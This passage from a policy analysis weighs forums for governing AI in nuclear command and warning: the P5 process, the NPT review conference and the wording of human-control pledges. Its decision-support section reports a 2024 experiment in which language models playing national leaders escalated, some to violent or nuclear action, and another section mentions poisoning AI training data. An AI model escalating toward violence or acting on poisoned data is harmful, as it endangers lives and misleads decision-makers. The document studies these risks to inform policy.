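# Choosing a forum to govern military AI near nuclear weapons: the P5 process, the NPT, the CCW and their alternatives

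## What has to be governed, and what a forum must provide

Several of the nine states with nuclear weapons are modernising their arsenals while bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces. Many governments would like agreed limits on how AI and nuclear weapons are combined, but it is far from obvious where they should negotiate them. Diplomats discuss nuclear weapons in one set of bodies and autonomous weapons in another, and each body has its own members and rules. In early 2025, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) found no forum that treated AI in the nuclear field as a subject of its own.

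Since the Cold War, Saltini explains, militaries have used rule-based programs for missile guidance, launch logistics and parts of early warning. These programs follow instructions written by people and work well in situations those instructions cover. The current worry is mostly about deep learning, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Deep learning models handle messy information far better, but they can give wrong answers with high confidence, and even their makers cannot fully trace how an input led to an output. A rule against "AI" that ignored this difference would also cover software that has been in service for decades.

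### The nine nuclear-armed states

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They are called the "P5" because they are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

The other four nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, though other parties still dispute the withdrawal's legal effect. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, which complicates any talks with it about how it commands them. Almost every other country belongs to the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

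### AI in early warning and decision support

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, software and links that warn of an attack, inform a nuclear decision and carry the order. A rule on AI could cover four different things in or near it:

- early warning and decision support
- communications and planning
- autonomous vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons
- conventional or cyber systems that use AI and threaten another state's nuclear forces

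Early warning gets most of the attention, and AI could help there. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators can rule out false tracks. AI might also detect a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes its readings for an attack. Keeping AI out of early warning altogether could therefore reduce safety somewhat.

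The same software can report a launch that never happened or miss a real one. Developers also have little real data on which to train a model for a nuclear crisis because there have been very few such crises, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

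The standard illustration is a Soviet false alarm of September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Oko, the Soviet Union's partly automated satellite warning system, and his job was to notify the leadership of any launch. The computer reported five missiles coming from the United States, one after the other. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), Petrov went against procedure, trusted his intuition and declared a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. In later interviews, Petrov also said he had reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

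If the same thing happened with modern AI in the system, a better classifier might recognise the glare and raise no alarm. But if it failed, and the software merged the satellite data with everything else it received into one assessment with a confidence figure, the officer would see only that conclusion, without the five odd tracks to puzzle over. Petrov distrusted his system, but an officer whose system had been right for ten years would have much less reason to. People under stress tend to defer to a machine's answer anyway, which is known as automation bias.

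Better sensor data would not always help either. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes a US false alarm in 1979 caused by a training tape in a live warning computer. Someone had to look outside the sensor data to recognize the error, because a realistic tape supplies all the signals of a real attack. An AI that worked only from those signals would almost certainly have treated the attack as real.

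Short decision times make these problems worse. Some states keep the option of launching on warning, which means firing their missiles before the incoming warheads land, and their leaders may have only minutes to decide. Faster analysis could leave them more of that time to think, but it could equally lead planners to expect leaders to decide faster.

Decision-support software goes beyond warning by suggesting what to do. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national decision-makers. All five showed some initial escalation, and most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear action. Those models are now several generations old and were not tuned for the task, so the experiment is better evidence of a type of failure than of how often it would occur today.

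It is hard to establish how much of this already exists, partly because governments keep most of the details secret. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, but thought its use in neighbouring systems all but certain. A year later, Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, described the US, Chinese and Russian militaries as "racing" to integrate AI tools into nuclear command and control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, likewise treats integration as under way. The difference may partly reflect real change over the year, and probably also depends on where each writer thinks NC3 ends.

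### AI in communications, planning and delivery

Using AI for planning seems less risky because planners have time to check the results. Lin counts time for human review as one mark of a lower-risk application, and Lin's examples include working out the best flight path for a cruise missile before a conflict starts. But leaders may have only minutes to use a plan that took months to write. Kimball worries that commanders will receive an algorithm's menu of responses without the more creative options, and will have no time to ask what was left out.

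According to the Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026), moving from old analogue equipment to digital networks makes communications faster and more resilient but also opens new cyber, space and electronic vulnerabilities. An AI model adds another vulnerability, because an attacker can corrupt its training data. If a government's communications fail during a crisis, it may not know whether the cause is a software fault or the start of an attack. If it fears that it will soon be unable to order retaliation, it has a reason to act early.

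The nuclear network also has no clear boundary. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* calls conventional and nuclear command systems "entangled." The Pentagon's plan for connecting its conventional networks includes integrating them with NC3, where appropriate, as a main line of effort. Software meant for conventional battles can therefore shape what a nuclear decision-maker believes, and Shanahan worries that the decision-maker might never know AI was involved. A rule that applied only to NC3, narrowly defined, would not cover that software.

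Autonomous delivery is more concrete. The term covers uncrewed aircraft, submarines and similar craft that would carry a nuclear weapon and navigate on their own. Su and colleagues report that probably none is in operation yet, although Russia's alleged work on the Poseidon underwater vehicle has made the idea less hypothetical. Even if humans alone decide to launch such a craft, problems could arise afterwards. It may be impossible to recall once it is out of contact. It may also malfunction near another state's territory, where that state cannot tell whether the craft's behaviour is accidental or ordered.

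Even here the line is hard to draw, because many aircraft and missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think a ban might have to cover all such "dual-capable" platforms. Otherwise a state could keep a banned platform by calling it conventional.

Automation may also have strategic value. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their argument rests on an old idea in deterrence theory, that an opponent finds it harder to dismiss a threat that no frightened leader can call off. This does not make the automation safe, but it means one cannot assume that every government will avoid it out of self-interest.

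### Conventional and cyber threats to nuclear forces

AI can raise nuclear risk without touching anyone's nuclear systems. Deterrence between nuclear-armed states depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Submarines provide it by hiding in the ocean, and mobile launchers by moving around on land. If AI and better sensors let an adversary reliably find these submarines and launchers, their owner may doubt that they would survive an attack. Shanahan sees this as an especially destabilising use of AI, because a state that expects to lose its weapons has an incentive to use them first.

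Su and colleagues show that governments and their advisers take seriously the prospect of AI helping to find nuclear forces. They cite a 2024 report from the US Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that argued for mobile land-based missiles, partly because AI and new sensors may expose American submarines. Chinese scholars worry about American tracking of mobile launchers. A state can respond by building more weapons or by adopting launch on warning. Launch on warning increases reliance on early-warning systems, so a state that fears an opponent's AI can end up depending more on its own automated warning.

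Attacks on command sites and sensors are a more immediate danger. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which Su and colleagues describe as having AI-based guidance, at an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The interval was that short because of missile speed and geography, not AI, but it would leave little time to check a machine's assessment.

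States without nuclear weapons can also pose such threats. According to Su and colleagues, Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. An agreement among only the nine nuclear-armed states would not cover such attacks.

### What "human control" means

Most official statements on the subject come down to the commitment that people, and not machines, will take the decision to use nuclear weapons. The usual name for this is human control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) sets out the vocabulary around it, which comes from debates about conventional arms:

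- A human is "in the loop" when the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets.
- A human is "on the loop" when the system can choose and attack targets without permission, while a supervisor can step in to stop it.
- In a fully automated system, people have no part in the loop.

These definitions concern who picks the target, but a nuclear decision is a longer process that runs from sensors and analysts through a national leader to launch crews. Lin describes a hypothetical automated chain that satisfies the formula but should not reassure anyone. It begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the president, with no human working anywhere along it. The president still decides, so there is a human in the loop, but one who knows nothing about the attack except what the software has supplied.

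The pledges differ on this point. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could be read to include warning and analysis, although the three have not said which actions count as critical. The statement Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* called it "a much simpler, less expansive statement" than the American pledge. Under the narrower wording, a state could automate its entire warning system without breaking its pledge.

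Platforms that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons add a further complication. Saalman (2026) points out in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that the United States applies a standard of "human control" to nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" to conventional force. It is unclear which standard a dual-capable bomber would have to meet. China has not made clear what it means by human control.

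Keating (2026) remarks in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who call for a human in the loop presumably have Petrov in mind. But Petrov's presence mattered only because he doubted the machine and was willing to act on that doubt. Neither "in the loop" nor "human control" requires that an operator have independent information, time, or permission to disagree. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle of human control into practice.

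### Why compliance is hard to check

Nuclear arms control has mostly limited things that others can see or measure. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines under construction, and missile tests are difficult to hide. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked like it from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from a missile, because their warheads differed.

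The use of AI in nuclear command is hard to observe from outside. A missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target, and a command post looks the same whether or not its analysts use AI. Lin argues that on-site inspections would help little, because an inspector would have to see the code actually running on the computer, and a determined state could disguise what that code does. A government could change the code after the inspectors leave. No nuclear-armed state is likely to open its nuclear command, control and communications software to a rival, which could search it for weaknesses. Lin concludes that any international limit on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

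Full access to a model might not settle the matter either. Researchers are developing methods to explain the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge these methods too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept. They propose research into monitoring the computing power that militaries use for AI, since it is at least a physical quantity. This might reveal the scale of a programme, but it would not show whether a particular warning centre had delegated its judgement to a model.

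Lin's conclusion seems right for software inside NC3, but its consequences depend on the rule. A state that promises not to use AI to hunt submarines gives up a military advantage while its rival might cheat, so few states would accept such a rule on trust. But most governments have reasons to keep people in charge of their own launch decisions even without a promise. Lin likewise holds that states can reduce the risks of their own AI through self-restraint. Governments would have less reason to keep people in charge if they came to see automation as strengthening their threats, in the way Schwartz and Horowitz suggest. Even so, the lack of inspection does less harm to a promise to keep people in charge than to a promise not to hunt submarines with AI.

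### Six tests for a forum

The same six questions apply to every venue in which states might negotiate such rules.

1. Who is a member? The five NPT nuclear-weapon states have the largest arsenals, but India and Pakistan face some of the shortest warning times and neither belongs to the treaty. Rules on conventional and cyber attacks would need states without nuclear weapons as well.

2. What does the mandate cover? A mandate is the agreed text that says what a body may discuss and what it may produce. One that is confined to conventional arms could exclude NC3, while one that is confined to nuclear weapons could exclude the drones and cyber tools that threaten them.

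3. How does the body decide? Under a consensus rule any participating state can block a text. Under majority voting a text can pass over the objections of the very states whose weapons it concerns, and they can then ignore it.

4. Can participants discuss secrets? No government will describe the weak points of its warning system in an open hall. A small closed meeting makes some frankness possible, at the price of leaving most states outside and unable to judge what took place.

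5. What kind of text can result? The possibilities run from a binding treaty through political declarations and technical guidelines to confidence-building measures such as hotlines and notifications. Some bodies can negotiate a treaty, and others can only issue a chair's summary.

6. Can anyone check compliance? For most uses of AI inside NC3 the answer at present is no, in any forum. Venues do differ in whether they can oblige states to report on what they do, let others question those reports, or arrange inspections of the things that remain visible, such as delivery vehicles. The absence of inspection need not prevent a treaty, since the Biological Weapons Convention has operated without a formal verification system for decades, but it limits how far states will rely on one another's word.

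## The P5 process: five nuclear powers in private

The P5 process is the smallest of the existing forums, a series of private meetings on nuclear matters among the five NPT nuclear-weapon states. Des Browne, then the UK's Defence Secretary, proposed such a conference in February 2008, and the five first met in London on 3 and 4 September 2009. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of documents for diplomats, reprints the statement they issued afterwards. They had discussed how to verify disarmament and respond to nuclear accidents, and about sharing definitions and information on their nuclear doctrines, which are their policies on when and how they would use their weapons.

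The process has no secretariat and no founding treaty. The chair rotates roughly once a year, and the country holding it convenes the meetings. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), attendees range from technical experts to deputy ministers. They meet infrequently, and never at the level of heads of state. All five countries must agree to anything they publish jointly.

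In the early years the five powers published a good deal. Their statements from Paris in 2011, Washington in 2012 and Geneva in 2013 discuss nuclear testing, fissile material and verification at length. At the Washington meeting, the Americans showed the others around their Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which handles notifications under arms control agreements. In Geneva, the Americans and Russians briefed the others on how New START, their treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, was working.

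The five also wrote a glossary of nuclear terms. They formed a working group led by China in 2011 and presented the result in 2015. The lack of agreed definitions is a large part of the problem with "human control", and the glossary is at least evidence that these governments can agree on some terms, though it took them four years.

### The leaders' statement of January 2022

The best-known product of the process is a statement that the five leaders issued on 3 January 2022, without meeting. They affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed in 1985. They added that they did not target their weapons at one another or any other state, and that each country intended to maintain and strengthen its own measures against unauthorised or unintended use.

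Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russian leaders began to hint at using nuclear weapons. The five had not set up a procedure for reporting on the statement or complaining about breaches of it.

The statement has still been of some use as a standard that states can appeal to. According to a United Nations record of a Disarmament Commission meeting, France criticised Russia's "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric", then urged all nuclear-weapon states to adhere to the 2022 text. France (2026) invoked it again on 1 May to answer remarks by other NPT members about French nuclear policy. The sentence is so general that both accuser and accused can claim to honour it. A joint sentence on human control would have the same weakness unless the five specified which decisions it covered.

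### The American proposal on human control

The United States, France and the United Kingdom made a pledge on human control in 2022. In the U.S. State Department's *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* (2025), an American official called it essential to draw this "clear red line" and said the United States had since encouraged China and Russia to do the same.

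Washington also wanted a shared commitment from all five. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) reports that Russia was reluctant to engage with US attempts to negotiate one. It cites a US statement of 22 July 2024 at an NPT preparatory meeting in Geneva.

Russia chaired the P5 process at the time. The day after the American statement, officials from the five states met in Geneva for the last event of Russia's term. The chair has the most influence over the agenda, though it cannot stop the others from raising a subject. The process has no secretariat, so there is no permanent staff to keep pursuing a neglected proposal between meetings.

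This American account of an American proposal does not establish Russia's reasons. Su and colleagues offer some general ones. States that believe they are behind may accept the risks of AI to catch up, and governments have begun to link AI to their older nuclear disputes. Progress in the P5 process as a whole has also stalled since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Any of these could be reason enough, and a Russian government at odds with three of the other four members may not have wanted to give Washington a success.

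Sources disagree about whether the five discussed AI at all. Su and colleagues write that they did, at American initiative. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) stated that the official process did not cover AI and nuclear weapons. Both could be right if the Americans raised the subject but it never became a regular item. Su and colleagues rely on a statement by a participating government, so theirs is the better evidence that somebody raised it, though neither account suggests sustained work.

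China partly shifted its position in November 2024, when President Xi affirmed the narrower statement with President Biden. By the end of that year, Russia was the only one of the five that had not made such a pledge with another member.

Unofficial experts have got further than the diplomats. On 4 December 2024, Chinese officials convened a P5 meeting in Dubai on nuclear doctrines. On the same day, a group of political figures, military officials and AI specialists from the same five countries met in Geneva to discuss AI in nuclear command. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) records some fairly specific ideas from the Geneva meeting. One is that humans should control the assessment of what an AI system reports, as well as the launch decision. Another is that a state using probabilistic AI to detect threats should have a second source of information to compare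 it with. The policy brief that came out of these talks adds an "air gap", meaning that no network should connect the launch command to the warning and decision-support systems.

These ideas would protect better against a false alarm than a promise that a human will decide. Petrov had some independent grounds for doubting his computer, and a second source of information would give a modern officer similar grounds. But the participants could not commit their governments to anything. They also judged that real transparency about such systems would need verification that did not look practical in the short term.

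### Chairs and meetings since 2023

Four countries have held the chair since 2023. The table draws on the official notices and the British report in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* and, for the latest meeting, on the Arms Control Association.

| Chair | Reported meetings | Subjects made public |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2023–24 | Riyadh, 29 February 2024; Geneva, 23 July 2024 | None in the reprinted notices |
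| China, from summer 2024 | Dubai, 4 December 2024 | Nuclear doctrines |
| United Kingdom, from September 2025 | Two, the later in December 2025 | Doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk, practical steps to reduce risk |
| France, from summer 2026 | New York, week of 5 October 2026 | None by any of the five governments |

AI does not appear in the right-hand column. British officials could have covered it under "perceptions of strategic risk", and the five powers could have discussed it in New York without telling anyone, but the public record for 2025 and 2026 does not show that either happened.

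France did not list AI among the priorities it announced for its term either. It promised to support measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on making fissile material for weapons, the entry into force of the nuclear test ban treaty, and talks on strategic stability. Those talks would have to take into account that France and the United Kingdom have far smaller arsenals than some of the others. AI could fit under the heading of strategic risks. France wanted that work to involve states without nuclear weapons, which would be a change for a process that has kept them out.

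Nuclear testing has taken up much of the attention instead. On 1 May 2026 France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed that the five discuss better ways to monitor tests. The Arms Control Association reports that on 8 October, in the same week as the New York meeting, an American official used a public event to accuse China of a secret nuclear test in 2020 and to repeat older accusations against Russia. Several diplomatic observers called the presentation "confrontational". Such conditions make it hard to discuss the software in one another's warning centres, but French experts seem resigned to them. Maitre, in *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, thinks preserving the dialogue despite strong opposition should remain a priority for France, so long as this does not stop France from criticising the others.

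The process may also have a rival. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats the 2022 sentence on nuclear war. It does not mention AI, and it leaves out France and the United Kingdom. A dialogue started by three presidents has more authority than a meeting of technical experts. If it becomes regular, the three may see little reason to take difficult subjects to the P5 process. But the dialogue does include Russia and China, whose agreement on human control the United States was seeking.

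### The proposal for "fail-safe" reviews

In February 2026 five policy networks, among them the Nuclear Threat Initiative and China's Grandview Institution, appealed to the P5 about nuclear "fail-safe" in *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026). Their request was more modest than a common rule on AI. In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own weapons, warning systems and command links for ways an accident, a false alarm or an intruder could lead to nuclear use, and then strengthens the safeguards. The US Congress ordered such a review in a defence law of December 2021.

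The networks called on every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards, and suggested such reviews as one way to do so. As a first step, they wanted the P5 to consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe, timed for the NPT Review Conference that opened in April 2026. Browne, who had proposed the first P5 conference eighteen years earlier, was one of the conveners. The signatories included a former head of Pakistan's army and a former commander of India's nuclear forces.

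The idea suits the P5 because it avoids most of what makes AI hard to negotiate. Each government would examine its own systems in secret, without having to show rivals anything. No one would need to define AI, since reviewers could examine any software that might mislead a decision-maker. The idea also builds on the leaders' 2022 promise to strengthen national measures against unintended use. Its drawbacks are that outsiders could not tell a thorough review from a perfunctory one, and that a government could complete its review and change nothing.

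No such statement appears to have followed. In its closing speech to the conference, France said the five had committed to launch a substantive dialogue on building confidence and reducing strategic risks, and to examine risk-reduction measures that could contribute to disarmament. Fail-safe reviews would fit under either commitment, but France did not mention them in the speech. In September the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still arguing for the reviews.

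### The four states outside

India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan take no part in the P5 process, so nothing it produces applies to them. Su and colleagues warn that the five may therefore refuse to accept limits even among themselves, because they think limits would put them at a disadvantage against those four states.

China's position shows how this could work. It plans for a possible conflict with the United States, but it also has a disputed border with nuclear-armed India. If the five agreed not to use AI to find mobile missile launchers, China would have to forgo it against India as well, while India would remain free to use AI to find Chinese launchers. India also has to think about Pakistan, so it would be slow to follow China's example unless Pakistan did the same.

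The United States would have a similar difficulty with North Korea. An American promise not to use AI to track mobile launchers might reassure Russia and China. But no American government is likely to give up a means of finding North Korean missiles, and software that can find one country's launchers can probably be adapted to find another's.

The objection has much less force against a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions. The United States loses nothing against North Korea by leaving the launch decision with the American president, and China likewise loses nothing against India by keeping humans in charge. The United States proposed such a promise in 2024, and the absence of the four other nuclear states seems unlikely to explain Russia's reluctance to join it.

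For India and Pakistan, though, the gap is real however it is measured. They are neighbours with very little warning time, as the BrahMos strike of May 2025 showed. Even if the five agreed on every useful limit on AI, that situation could remain unchanged.

The usual reply is that the five own nearly all the weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025:

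- Russia had 5,459, the United States 5,177, China 600, France 290 and the United Kingdom 225, which makes 11,751.
- India had 180, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 50, which makes 490.

The five powers hold 11,751 of the world's 12,241 nuclear warheads, or 96 per cent. Russia and the United States alone hold 87 per cent. The five's combined share was the same a year earlier.

These figures are a good reason to include the five in any agreement, since a war between the states with the largest arsenals would be the worst. But they are a poor guide to where a mistaken launch is most likely, which depends more on how often two states fight and how much time their leaders have to think. India and Pakistan's combined 350 warheads are under 3 per cent of the world's total but more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

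A second reply, from the Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group, is that the P5 should agree on a framework first and then extend it to all nuclear states. They suggest starting either with officials, who could put AI on the regular agenda of the P5 process and work upwards, or with the five leaders, who could issue a short statement on human primacy and tell their officials to fill in the details. The UN Security Council, where the same five have vetoes, might then endorse the result.

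Extending a P5 text to the other nuclear-armed states would not be simple. India has always rejected the NPT's division between recognised nuclear powers and everyone else, and is unlikely to sign a text written by a group that excludes it. Israel could not sign as a nuclear-armed state without admitting that it is one. Many NPT members would also object if the five invited the other nuclear-armed states to join, because the invitation might look like recognition of those states' weapons. Each government could instead make its own declaration in matching words, which would avoid these problems.

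This has a small precedent. In 2024 Pakistan endorsed a text from the REAIM summit, a conference on military AI, that repeats the formula on human control from the French, British and American paper of 2022. China attended the summit but did not endorse the text, so one state outside the NPT accepted the wording before all of the five had. The plan to start with the five assumes they can agree, which has been the hard part so far.

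### The process against the six tests

Apart from its membership, the main weakness of the P5 process is that it decides by consensus. It has fewer possible objectors than the NPT, with five governments rather than roughly 190, but they include the main rivals, and one reluctant government seems to have been enough to prevent agreement on human control.

Because the P5 process has no written mandate, the five states are freer than members of most forums to choose what they discuss. They could take up AI in conventional missiles or cyber attacks on warning systems at their next meeting without amending anything. But they are not obliged to, and a subject can drop off the agenda when the chair changes.

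The best feature of the P5 process is its secrecy, which allows franker discussion, within limits. Even in private, Russia will not describe the weak points of its warning system to the United States. But officials could tell one another which kinds of automation they would find most alarming in a rival's forces, or what they count as an action "critical to informing" a nuclear decision. They would be less likely to try out answers in front of 190 delegations. Secrecy also means that other governments learn very little, and after the October 2026 meeting they could not tell whether AI had come up.

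The P5 process has produced political statements and a glossary, but it has no way to check whether states keep their promises. NPT members can ask questions about a P5 statement at NPT meetings, but they cannot require an answer. The process is therefore poorly suited to limits on tracking submarines or mobile launchers, which a state would not accept without verification. It is better suited to a joint promise on human control or to the fail-safe statement.

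Even those need more goodwill than the five had in October 2026. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group have also suggested adding AI to the P5 glossary. A glossary entry would commit Russia to less than a pledge would, and it would make the five find out whether they mean the same thing by "human control" before they promise it.

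## The NPT review process: near-universal membership and a consensus rule

The five governments of the P5 process also belong to the NPT, where nearly every other country can question them about their weapons. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, the five nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament, and all parties may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

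Many non-nuclear parties believe they have kept their side of this bargain and the five nuclear-weapon states have not. Other delegations will therefore ask what any AI proposal made in this forum does for disarmament.

### Review conferences and final documents

The parties normally hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in the three years before it. At each conference they try to agree by consensus on a final document, which records how well they think the treaty is working and what they intend to do next. The rules of procedure have long allowed a two-thirds vote on matters of substance once every effort at consensus has failed, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way.

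A final document can set tasks. In 2010 the parties asked the five nuclear-weapon states to report on their disarmament steps by 2014, and all five submitted reports under common headings. But a final document cannot amend the treaty, and a government can abandon the commitments it made there. In 2000 the parties, including the United States, supported preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a US–Soviet agreement that limited missile defences, but the United States left that treaty two years later. At a preparatory meeting in 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026), the United States objected to reaffirming past NPT commitments at all. An AI commitment in a final document would be about as secure as these earlier ones, because other governments could cite it to the five but could not enforce it.

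When the parties cannot agree, the chair of a meeting may publish a personal summary instead. In the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024), from a preparatory session in Geneva, the chair warns that the text "is not agreed language". A paragraph on AI in such a summary would show little more than that somebody had raised the subject.

### Where AI could fit in the treaty

The treaty dates from 1968 and does not mention command systems, early warning or automation. Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient. The negotiators had other countries and groups in mind, and it would be a strained reading to count a computer program as a recipient.

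Article VI is a more natural place. It obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race and to achieve disarmament. A limit on using AI to find an opponent's submarines would fit this article quite well, because it would remove one reason to build more weapons. A pledge on human control fits less well, since a government could honour it while doubling its arsenal. The preamble, in which the parties recognise the need to make every effort to avert nuclear war, provides a looser basis.

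Article VIII provides for the review conferences. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *One Day To Go*, an analysis written during the 2026 conference, that the conference's president cited this article to support a draft in which the parties would "decide" on particular steps. The article also allows amendments, but the requirements are so strict that the parties have never amended the treaty. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's governing board.

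The conference agenda would allow delegations to raise AI under several headings. As reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), it covers the treaty article by article and adds an item on the treaty's role in strengthening international peace and security. Williams (2020) argued in *Remaining relevant* that the NPT must address emerging technologies.

### The 2022 working paper and the national reports of 2026

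France, the United Kingdom and the United States brought their pledge on human control to the August 2022 review conference. Their working paper is numbered NPT/CONF.2020/WP.70 because the pandemic had delayed the conference by two years. The three promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing ...", as quoted by the Arms Control Association.

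Executing a decision means carrying it out, from sending and authenticating the order to launching the weapon. If the pledge covered only execution, it would bar software from firing a missile on its own but allow everything leading up to the leader's decision to be automated. Informing a decision happens earlier, when analysts judge whether a radar track is a missile and officers explain the options. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 happened at this earlier stage, since Petrov's role was only to report.

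The paper's wording leaves unclear, for example, whether filtering data before an analyst sees it counts as "critical". Suppose that software discards thousands of sensor tracks an hour as harmless and an analyst sees only the rest. The analyst controls the final assessment, but the software may already have discarded evidence that mattered.

American wording has shifted since then. In a defence law for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress asked for positive human actions "in execution of decisions by the President", but left out informing those decisions. The Trump administration restored informing in the US national report to the 2026 review conference, promising that a human would always be in the loop for both "informing" and "executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

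The new sentence omits the phrase "all actions critical to". This could broaden the promise, since it is no longer confined to critical actions, but it could also weaken it. Under the 2022 wording, people must control each critical action. Under the 2026 wording, a single analyst somewhere in the warning chain might count as the human in the loop for informing, even if software did everything else. Still, the report restates the policy under a new president, while Washington was dropping or disputing many other NPT commitments.

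France's national report referred to the 2022 paper. Russia's, in an unofficial machine translation, stated that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest leadership. This wording is vague, and a decisive role is less than control. But Russia had been reluctant to negotiate a common pledge among the five, and in its report it made its own statement to the other parties. National reports may achieve more than joint texts because each government can choose words it is willing to defend.

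### The AI paragraph, draft by draft

The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April with Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the United Nations, as president. Viet circulated the first version of the final document, the "zero draft", on 6 May, followed by four revisions. The paragraph on human control came from the president's text, and the Arms Control Association's weekly reports do not attribute it to any one country.

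The table follows the paragraph through all five versions. It draws on the Arms Control Association, Elbahtimy and the United Nations. The fuller wording of the first three versions comes from an anonymous online comparison, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*. Nobody has verified that comparison, but it matches the phrases on this subject that the other three sources quote.

| Draft | Date in 2026 | Human control | AI and other technology |
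|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 May | Over nuclear weapons, at all times | Parties to seek measures against risks from emerging technologies, including entangled conventional and nuclear forces and interference with command and control |
| Rev. 1 | 13 May | Over decisions to use nuclear weapons, at all times | As before, with AI now named |
| Rev. 2 | 17 May | As before, now "full and effective" | AI still named; examples of risks removed; possible benefits added |
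| Rev. 3 | 21 May | Nothing | Discussion of "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" |
| Rev. 4 | By 22 May | Nothing | As in Rev. 3 |

The Arms Control Association reported that many states supported the zero draft's wording on human control. Several found the draft too weak on AI in nuclear command and control, and several wanted to add a requirement that decisions on nuclear weapons use always remain under effective human control. The association's *Into the Final Week* links the mention of AI in Rev. 1 to this pressure.

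If the anonymous comparison is accurate, however, Viet replaced human control over "nuclear weapons" at all times with human control over "decisions to employ" them, rather than adding the second to the first. This made the paragraph narrower. The original wording could cover an autonomous underwater vehicle already on its way with a nuclear warhead, while the new wording would no longer apply once somebody had launched it. The new wording also included "control and involvement" from the 2022 working paper but left out "informing", so a state with a fully automatic warning system could have accepted it.

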